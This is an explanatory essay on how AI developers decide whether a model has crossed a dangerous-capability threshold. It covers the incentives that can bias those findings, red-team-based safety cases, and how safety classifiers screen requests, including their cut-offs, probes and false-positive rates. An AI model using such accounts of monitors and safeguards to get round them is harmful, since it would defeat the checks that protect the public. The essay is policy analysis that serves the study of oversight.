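# What conceding a dangerous capability threshold costs an AI developer

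## What it means to concede a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says that a model needs stronger safeguards. A model crosses the most familiar threshold when it can give real help to someone with basic scientific training who is trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also explains how they test models and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. A developer makes a concession when it states publicly that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it cannot rule out a crossing. A conclusion that the model has not reached the threshold is called a below-threshold finding. The developer is usually judging its own product, and it pays for the safeguards if it concedes.

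### How a safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nine included conditions for holding back a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

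Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. In the plain form given in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. Its example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably keep that advice from a determined user, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still support such a promise, because it requires safeguards soon if the danger comes soon, and little spending beyond the tests if it doesn't. Most of the expense therefore depends on whether the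 model is found to have the capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools they could have used in 2021. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

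Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. Slower "deep dives" can follow, with probing by human experts, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside groups. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide its capabilities, and OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what a skilled user might later get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so no score is decisive by itself. Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI (2026)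 still described this framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Every company relies heavily on judgement, and few outsiders check it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power, and that there are no standardised external audits of compliance.

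### The inability argument and what replaces it

While a model stays below its thresholds, the developer has a simple case for releasing it, called an inability argument: the model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual structure of this argument. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, works out how someone might cause a catastrophe with an unrestricted copy of the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. If the model still fails after extra training on those tasks, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability.

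The conclusion also holds only if the extra training brings out whatever ability the model has, the model does not acquire the ability later, while in use, and the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. Clymer and colleagues consider the last assumption hard to justify, because users keep finding new software to combine with a model and no team will think of all of it.

Where the argument does hold, though, it still holds if someone steals the model or removes its training to refuse. A model that cannot help build a weapon needs no filter on customers' requests and no special security for its weights, as far as that danger goes. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

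A developer that concedes a dangerous capability threshold can no longer argue that its model is unable to do the harm. It must instead argue that its safeguards will keep people who want to do the harm from getting the help they need from the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model whose dangerous ability the developer has confirmed, and states that an inability case is then no longer available. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between the two arguments.

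Clymer and colleagues work through an example that shows how much more a developer must do after conceding a threshold. Experts write a representative set of dangerous requests. A red team tries to get them answered despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many hours each success takes. A quantitative model combines those hours with estimates of how long a novice would persist and how likely the attempt would be to succeed. This produces an estimate of the harm that the release adds, which must stay under a limit fixed beforehand. The red team keeps testing after release, and the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit. The example allows a month for this, a figure that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

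A safety argument that relies on a model's defences needs upkeep for as long as the model is on sale, and one good jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past those defences, can undo it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable of serious harm. It expected these arguments to stop working once systems crossed dangerous thresholds, when the stakes would also be higher. Developers have not perfected the arguments that replace them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

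### Four verdicts

OpenAI's committee can decide that a threshold was "crossed" or "not crossed", or put off the answer with more research. Developers publish more graded verdicts than these, and four recur.

A model may be clearly below the threshold. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far below" its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and released it with ordinary protections, although it had improved on some weapons-related test tasks.

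A developer may also find that a model is close to a threshold but has not crossed it. In 2025 OpenAI described its deep research model as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. This is still a below-threshold finding, so OpenAI does not have to add new safeguards for that release, though its framework commits it to start building them once a crossing looks likely.

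The strongest concession is that a model has clearly crossed the threshold. OpenAI first assessed that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra did meet that threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it from step to step. OpenAI had placed no earlier model at that level.

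A developer may say that it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a verdict between "near" and "clearly crossed". Taken literally, this means the company has shown neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safely short of dangerous. In practice it is a concession, partly because a developer's rules can require the same protections in cases of doubt as for a confirmed crossing. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic explained that its policy required the higher protections both when a model reached a threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

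An inability argument requires a developer to show that its model lacks the dangerous capability. A developer that cannot show this has to rely on safeguards, built to the same standard as if the model had plainly crossed the threshold. Applying those safeguards without deciding that the model has crossed is called precautionary activation. It lets the developer make a milder public statement than conceding the threshold would require, and lift the protections if later tests put the model below it.

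### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026), in the February post that introduced a rewritten version of its policy, reported that it had remained at "cannot rule out" rather than soon reaching a firm answer. The company had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to make a strong case that the risk was high.

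Quick tests can show that a model is far below a capability threshold, but not that it has reached one. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that most of them use a task strictly easier than the one that matters, such as answering questions about biology. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons. If it can answer them, the test gives the developer no evidence of safety and very little evidence of danger, because a real weapons project also requires laboratory skill, materials and months of troubleshooting.

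Testing directly whether a model helps novices make and release a weapon would require asking them to do it, so nobody can run that experiment. The nearest substitute has volunteers perform comparable steps on something harmless in a laboratory, which is expensive and slow. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this sort and still called the results ambiguous, adding that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. As long as models improve at this pace, more testing of the same kind will not resolve the uncertainty, and the developer has to rely on judgement when the decision imposes the greatest burden.

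Some frameworks deal with this by adding a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests suggest that a model is close to the dangerous ability. A buffer makes it less likely that a dangerous model goes without safeguards. But some models will get safeguards they did not need, and the developer will pay for these without ever learning which models they were.

### The first two concessions

Anthropic made the first large concession in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as the stricter standard. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

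According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn by running them. Testing of that next model, Claude Opus 4, then strengthened the case. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers told the company that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

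Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 required ASL-3, only that it could not rule this out. It was still evaluating the model and might return it to the baseline. It had determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4, as its policy required before any release under ASL-3. It had also determined that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic relied on safeguards rather than an inability argument, saying it believed the new measures made Opus 4 robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It presented the use of ASL-3 as voluntary caution, which the policy allowed. But because the policy also had a rule for models not yet shown to be far enough below the thresholds, it is not clear that Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under the baseline without first finishing the evaluation.

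OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards. It did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was its own definition of High. But earlier models had been close to that threshold, and OpenAI believed that recent gains, though each looked minor by itself, could together take a model past it.

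The test results behind the decision are a typical example of the zone of ambiguity. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the model scored below the median of a group of experts with doctorates. It beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting, but so did GPT-4o, a much older model for which OpenAI had made no such concession. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the new model ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged one and a half.

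Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it would substantially help people who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. They worried more about a resourceful, persistent novice. None of this meets OpenAI's definition of crossing the threshold, but it is hard to see how it could support a confident finding of "clearly below". The same evidence would also have fitted a verdict of "near", so the timing of the concession depended a good deal on OpenAI's willingness to count small steps together.

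Both concessions were narrow. OpenAI found that the same model was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's new filters at first covered only biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers, not only these two, applied heightened safeguards as a precaution during 2025, either after early warnings or because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

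### What a concession can cost

A developer that makes a concession, precautionary or not, may face costs of these kinds:

- Filters on requests and answers use computing power and block some harmless work.
- A release may come late, or reach only customers whom the developer has vetted.
- The model weights need protection from more capable thieves.
- Customers may leave for a rival that has made no comparable concession.
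- The developer's own finding may bring legal duties with it.
- Governments, customers and investors may treat the announcement as a reason to step in or stay away.

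## Why the cost of a finding can bend the finding

Critics of safety frameworks argue that because a developer knows about these costs while it is still testing the model, findings will lean towards "below the threshold" over many decisions. A concession is expensive, and the whole expense arrives at once when the verdict changes. The company that would bear it also decides the verdict, and the evidence is often ambiguous enough for a careful person to decide either way.

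Nobody has to lie for this to happen. But every step has to hold, and there is a serious objection to each.

### Whether a concession costs more than it brings in

A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling people that the model is powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers can also improve their reputation by submitting to credible independent scrutiny and showing how they respond to the weaknesses evaluators find. If gains like these outweigh the costs, the developer has a reason to exaggerate the danger rather than understate it.

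Ding's paper helps to show how far this objection goes. It models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger and can either publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders act, for instance by patching software, and the laboratory gains from that because an industry-wide accident would hurt it too. But a rival that sees the warning may infer that the laboratory is making fast progress, and speed up its own research. The laboratory warns when

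k ≤ b − K × x

where k is the cost of preparing the report, b the benefit of warning, x the chance that the rival speeds up, and K what the laboratory loses if the rival does.

K is larger for an advanced laboratory, which has a lead to protect, so it warns less often. In an invented example where b is 10, x is one half, and K is 4 for an ordinary laboratory and 12 for an advanced one, the ordinary laboratory will warn if the reporting cost is no more than 8, and the advanced one only if it is no more than 4. If reporting costs are spread evenly over a wide range, the advanced laboratory warns half as often. Ding also assumes that advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the laboratories most likely to have something to warn about also have the most reason to withhold the warning.

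The benefits of warning explain why some laboratories speak up, but they don't remove the incentive to stay silent. This result comes from a theoretical model in which a laboratory can publish or withhold its evidence but can't slant it. The model therefore applies more to a developer's willingness to announce a finding than to how the developer reaches one.

### The notch

Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold at which costs jump. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of an American tax credit for people who save for retirement. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50 per cent of their savings up to a limit, while a couple with $30,001 could claim only 20 per cent. The extra dollar of income could cost a couple as much as $600.

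*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes a kink, which changes the slope of the choices open to people, from a notch, which changes their level. An ordinary tax bracket is a kink. Somebody just above it pays the higher rate on only a few dollars and would gain almost nothing by earning less, whereas somebody just above a notch could avoid the whole jump in what they owe. Governments sometimes replace a notch with a kink, as the United States did in 2010 when it extended an $8,000 credit for first-time home buyers and replaced its sharp income limit with a gradual phase-out.

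A capability threshold resembles what Slemrod calls a characteristic notch. Officials look at many features of a case, some hard to measure, and then give an either-or ruling, such as whether a company's liability counts as debt or equity. The old text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked this way. A model either stayed "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or needed the full set of stricter safeguards, with no partial set for models in between.

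In practice, though, the jump in cost can be less abrupt than the rule implies. A developer may start building its safeguards early, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, and it will then have already spent that money, whatever it concludes about the model. Later models can use the same safeguards, so conceding the same threshold a second time should cost less.

This objection is largely right, and it narrows the argument. Developers should have a fairly weak incentive to find that a model is below a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold already exist. The incentive should be strongest where nobody knows how to build the safeguards in time, because conceding that the model has reached the threshold then means holding it back.

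### The company as its own judge

The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" even under the rewritten policy.

However, the people who test a model are often not the people who sell it, and some of them may have taken the job because the danger worries them. Testers also know the model better than any outsider, and outside judges have interests of their own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger thezvi distrusts developers' judgement of their own arguments but grants that a government with a veto over releases could use that veto as leverage.

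Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, points out in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that an outside reviewer gains the standing to comment publicly on private information. If the reviewer is unreasonable, the company can't easily argue back without revealing sensitive details. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, since many of Anthropic's employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

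These are good reasons to be careful about handing the decision to somebody else, but weaker reasons to trust the developer's own decision. A conscientious testing team protects the finding only if its view prevails, and at OpenAI, for example, senior management can reject the safety group's recommendations on safeguards. Outside testers add less protection if the developer controls what they publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company influence which findings the public sees.

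### Evidence that allows either verdict

Tests often don't give a clear answer, so it matters more who interprets the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluating frontier systems "nascent" and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

The definitions also leave room for judgment. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the wording of Anthropic's weapons threshold, which required the company to compare what people could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. Nobody can observe that comparison directly, and two honest experts could look at the same test scores and disagree about what people could achieve in that year.

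Uncertain evidence leaves room for bias but doesn't determine its direction. A cautious developer can treat doubt as a reason to concede the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025. The bias must therefore come from the developer's stake in the finding. A rule like Anthropic's, which resolved doubt in favour of caution, helps, but someone at the company still has to decide how far below the threshold is far enough.

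The evidence is sometimes clear. OpenAI, for example, could state outright that Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold. Clearer evidence leaves less room for a developer's incentives to influence the finding.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how far a developer's interests can diverge from everyone else's. All the figures in it are invented. Let C be the net cost of conceding, p the chance that the model is past the threshold, q the chance that a wrong denial comes to light, and L the developer's loss if it does. A developer that counts only its own losses concedes when

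C < p × q × L

Suppose conceding costs $200 million, a wrong denial has a one-in-five chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the developer $2 billion. Then q × L is $400 million, and the developer concedes only when p is greater than 0.5.

Now suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do $10 billion of harm to society, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. At the same $200 million cost, society would want the developer to concede once p passed 0.02. When p is between 0.02 and 0.5, the developer does better by denying that the model has crossed the threshold, even though society would be better off if it conceded. Many of the cases that developers describe as "cannot rule out" presumably fall in that range.

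The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | Concession worthwhile when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Developer, original figures | 0.50 |
| Developer, conceding costs only $50 million | 0.125 |
| Developer, chance of exposure falls to one in ten | 1.00 (never) |
| Developer gives harm to others a tenth of the weight of its own losses | 0.14 |
| Society, same cost of conceding | 0.02 |
| Society, safeguards also cost users $300 million | 0.05 |

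With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the developer gains nothing by conceding, even if it is certain that the model is dangerous. Outsiders who can test models and employees who can speak up therefore matter a great deal, because they make exposure more likely.

If the leaders of AI companies care about catastrophe, as defenders of the companies often say, the gap shrinks a lot, as the row for the developer that gives some weight to other people shows. It closes only if the leaders give the harm to strangers nearly its full weight.

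The figure for society is also rougher than it looks. Filters on a model inconvenience researchers and other users, a burden the developer doesn't fully bear, and counting it raises the level of risk at which society should want a concession. On the other hand, some of the developer's loss is only a transfer. If a customer leaves for an equally safe rival, the rival gains the business, so society as a whole may be no poorer.

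### How a finding can lean without a lie

The developer in this model knows p. If it put the chance at 40 per cent and published a confident finding of "below", it would be deceiving people. Real testers seldom have such a number. They have results and an impression that forms while they are deciding what to test next.

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) describe how people form motivated beliefs by trading accuracy against desirability, usually implicitly. Depending on what is at stake, people may avoid information, think wishfully or resist evidence. On this account, people who stand to lose more by conceding a threshold can sincerely come to hold a more optimistic belief. The theory concerns people in general and doesn't establish that any particular testing team has reasoned this way. But testing a model for dangerous abilities involves several points at which sincere optimism can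 affect the result.

The result of a capability test depends partly on how much effort testers put into drawing out the ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the results of such tests as an estimate of the lower bound of what a system can do. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but a model that fails may also have it and need better instructions, better software tools or more attempts to show it. Weak effort can therefore make the estimate too low. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent in the first week of testing and would score 60 per cent after a month's work on its tools, and the developer has set 50 per cent as the score that calls for a closer look. A team that stops after a week would report an accurate score that doesn't trigger the closer look.

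The choice of tests also matters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns that companies may choose strategically which evaluations to conduct. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, arguing that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. That argument is based more on companies' incentives than on measurements of what they do. No single test settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, so favoring some tests over others need not look odd. When results are as mixed as those for ChatGPT agent, a developer could defend giving more weight to either the weaker or the stronger scores.

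Someone then has to decide when to stop testing. People naturally double-check an alarming result, because it could be a mistake and acting on it would be expensive, but they give a reassuring result less scrutiny. In another invented example, a test gives an alarm 70 per cent of the time when a model is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, and each run is independent. One team repeats the test after an alarm and concedes only if the second run also gives an alarm. It catches 49 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 4 per cent of safe ones. Another team repeats the test after a reassuring result and concedes if either run gives an alarm. It catches 91 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 36 per cent of safe ones. Both teams report every result honestly and can give a respectable reason for their procedure. A company that loses much more from false alarms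 than from missed dangers will find the first team's reason more persuasive.

Finally, a verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance that a model is past the threshold. A developer that must show the model is safely below the threshold has to concede, while one that concedes only when the evidence shows a crossing can release the same model with ordinary protections. Anthropic's old policy favoured caution by putting the burden on the company. But thezvi doubts that this constrains a company much when the company also decides whether it has met the burden, since a developer can always make a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough.

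A developer can limit some of this bias by setting the threshold scores before testing, as OpenAI does, which makes it harder to change the threshold after seeing the results. But that doesn't determine how hard the testers should try or how far to trust the scores.

### An account from inside Anthropic

The most direct testimony that these incentives are real comes from Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea of safety frameworks and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. When the company replaced that policy in February 2026, he published an account of what had gone wrong, which he presented as his view and not the company's.

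Karnofsky's complaint about "wrong incentives" concerns the levels above ASL-3, the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's next weapons threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and its upper threshold for AI research covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. People at the company generally understood that crossing either would require it to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

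According to Karnofsky, risk assessment came under "distortive pressure" because staff knew that declaring a model past a dangerous capability threshold could do Anthropic extreme damage. He thought the public would gain little in return. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and there was similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

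This is good evidence that the incentive exists and that people who assess risk can feel it, because employees rarely volunteer such things about their own company. But Karnofsky had a reason to stress the pressure, since he had been urging Anthropic for a year to drop the commitments that caused it. His assurance that the company's calls were reasonable is harder to weigh. If the theory of motivated belief is right, someone under this kind of pressure would have trouble noticing its effect on his own judgement.

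Karnofsky also describes a demanding requirement that worked well. Under the old policy, Anthropic could not easily offer a model past the ASL-3 threshold without strong defences against jailbreaks, and he believes it would not have built defences of that quality otherwise. The work needed cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. A developer can therefore reduce the burden of a finding by preparing for it, if the preparation is feasible. He concludes that requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that unachievable ones can distort risk assessment.

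### Changing the judge or dropping the promise

Williams and Freund summarise Anthropic's reasoning the same way. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one, which could have misled the public about the risk. To fix this, Anthropic removed the promise to pause when it rewrote its policy.

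A commenter on Karnofsky's post, aysja, argued instead that if the threat of a pause pressures a company to misrepresent the danger, that should call its ability to govern itself into question. In aysja's account, Anthropic had removed the threat, which left it little reason to understate the danger but also left it free to deploy a dangerous model. Aysja also argued that the underlying conflict between commercial success and safety would grow as models improved. Aysja didn't propose an outside judge, but the objection suggests a role for one. If the company can't be relied on to report that it has crossed the threshold, someone else could make that finding and the promise to pause could stay in place.

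Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and that feeling it does not imply a failure of governance. He said people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, without anyone being to blame. This is a fair answer to a charge of misconduct, but it does less to answer the worry about bias, since a finding can be just as biased when no executive has applied pressure.

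A better defence of Anthropic's choice is that a new judge would not have made the required safeguards easier to build. An honest finding from an outsider would still have forced a pause, which Karnofsky thought would be harmful while rivals carried on. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was proceeding without equivalent ones. They argue that relying on that clause would have created another perverse incentive, to claim that Anthropic's model added little risk even when it added a lot.

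They don't think this justifies leaving the company to judge itself. Anthropic had said that no well-established organisations existed to review its risk assessments more broadly, and they reply that Anthropic could help create some, for instance by committing to work with them. Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, accepts that its new risk reports are more likely to be honest and complete because they can't block a release. Williams and Freund see a drawback in that. A pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report would provoke the same reaction if it found the risk unacceptably high but still justified going ahead.

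## Classifiers, refusals and lost usefulness

Customers are most likely to notice a concession when a model stops answering some of their harmless questions. These refusals, called false positives, make the product less useful. They usually come from a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks any it scores as dangerous. Classifiers also take computing power to run, and building them takes staff away from other work.

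### How a classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier design that Anthropic published in January 2025. The designers write a set of rules, called a constitution, in ordinary language. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, which the designers translate and reword to add variety. They then train a smaller model on these examples to score new conversations for danger.

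One classifier checks the request. A second checks the answer as the main model writes it, updating its score with each new piece of text, so the system can stop an answer partway through if the score passes a cut-off chosen by the developer. A stricter cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic's first prototype, tuned to be very hard to defeat, refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. An improved version with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74 per cent. Another version, built with the same methods but with rules on chemical weapons alone, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, the figure Anthropic usually quotes. The wider rules presumably account for most of the difference, so a developer that has to cover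 several kinds of weapon will probably block more harmless work than it would expect from the 0.38-point figure.

### The computing bill

The version with chemical-weapons rules added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first screen that needs much less computing. The screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores each exchange using intermediate numbers the language model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computing. Only exchanges with suspicious scores go on to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the request and the answer together.

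In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on would therefore have ended in a block. The probe, as the first screen, can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little computing and the customer never sees it.

The paper's own figures show where the saving comes from. Let the second classifier cost 1 unit for each exchange it reads. An intermediate version used another small classifier, about a third as expensive, as the first screen, and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. Its average cost per exchange was

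1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

With the probe, the first term almost disappears:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

That is about an eighth of the cost, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system would add roughly 1 per cent overhead if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. The previous generation's 23.7 per cent overhead was measured on a different model, so the ratio of the two figures would be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system needs 3.5 per cent of the computing its predecessor needed, which is a better comparison. Since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent, the estimate of roughly 1 per cent looks reasonable.

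If a developer spent $1 billion a year running its models, its bill for classifiers would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. That saving is more than the $200 million that conceding cost the hypothetical developer in the previous section. The cost of computing may have been a serious reason to avoid a concession in early 2025, but it's hard to see it as one now.

### How many harmless requests get blocked

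A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.38 per cent blocks 380,000 of every 100 million harmless requests, while one with a rate of 0.05 per cent blocks 50,000. Anthropic presents the lower rate as an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the published percentages don't all measure the same thing.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.38 points | Rise in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, compared with the same model without classifiers; rules on chemical weapons only |
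| 0.073% | Share of production queries that the previous generation refused, in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison |
| 0.036% | The same measure for the intermediate version with two small classifiers |
| 0.05% | Share of all Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries that the new system flagged in its one-month trial |

The 0.38-point figure is based on about 19 extra refusals in the sample. The 0.05 per cent refusal rate covers all queries, including any that really were dangerous, so the number of harmless requests blocked should be somewhat lower than 50,000. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.05 per cent. The final system refused slightly more than the intermediate version did, which the designers accepted because it used much less computing. Most of the progress since 2025 has been in reducing the computing needed.

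The average block rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose that the 1 per cent of users who work in biology send 1 per cent of the 100 million requests and receive all the blocks. At an average rate of 0.05 per cent, they would lose 50,000 of their million requests, or 5 per cent. At the older average rate of 0.38 per cent, they would lose 38 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, a biologist who sends ten requests in a sitting has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one block, if blocks fall at random among biologists' requests.

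This is an extreme case, since some of the blocked requests will come from other people, but Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. A developer can truthfully report a tiny average increase in refusals while making its product nearly useless to a particular profession.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected partners. Anthropic regarded models of this class as a substantial risk in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request, the system usually sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. The user saw a notice each time.

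Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent of queries in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many requests. If each session held 20 requests, for example, and blocks fell at random, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 per cent of requests. Fable's classifiers also covered a much wider range of uses, including cyberattacks and attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers.

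Anthropic had chosen to block many requests that it thought were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes requests as lying on a range from plainly safe to plainly dangerous. A classifier set to block only the dangerous end would miss some dangerous requests by mistake, so Anthropic also blocks requests somewhat nearer the safe end, which it calls a "safety margin". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a minor one may unlock only requests within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

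Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with nearly all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. A developer in this position can make everybody wait or give some users a poor product, and Anthropic chose the second.

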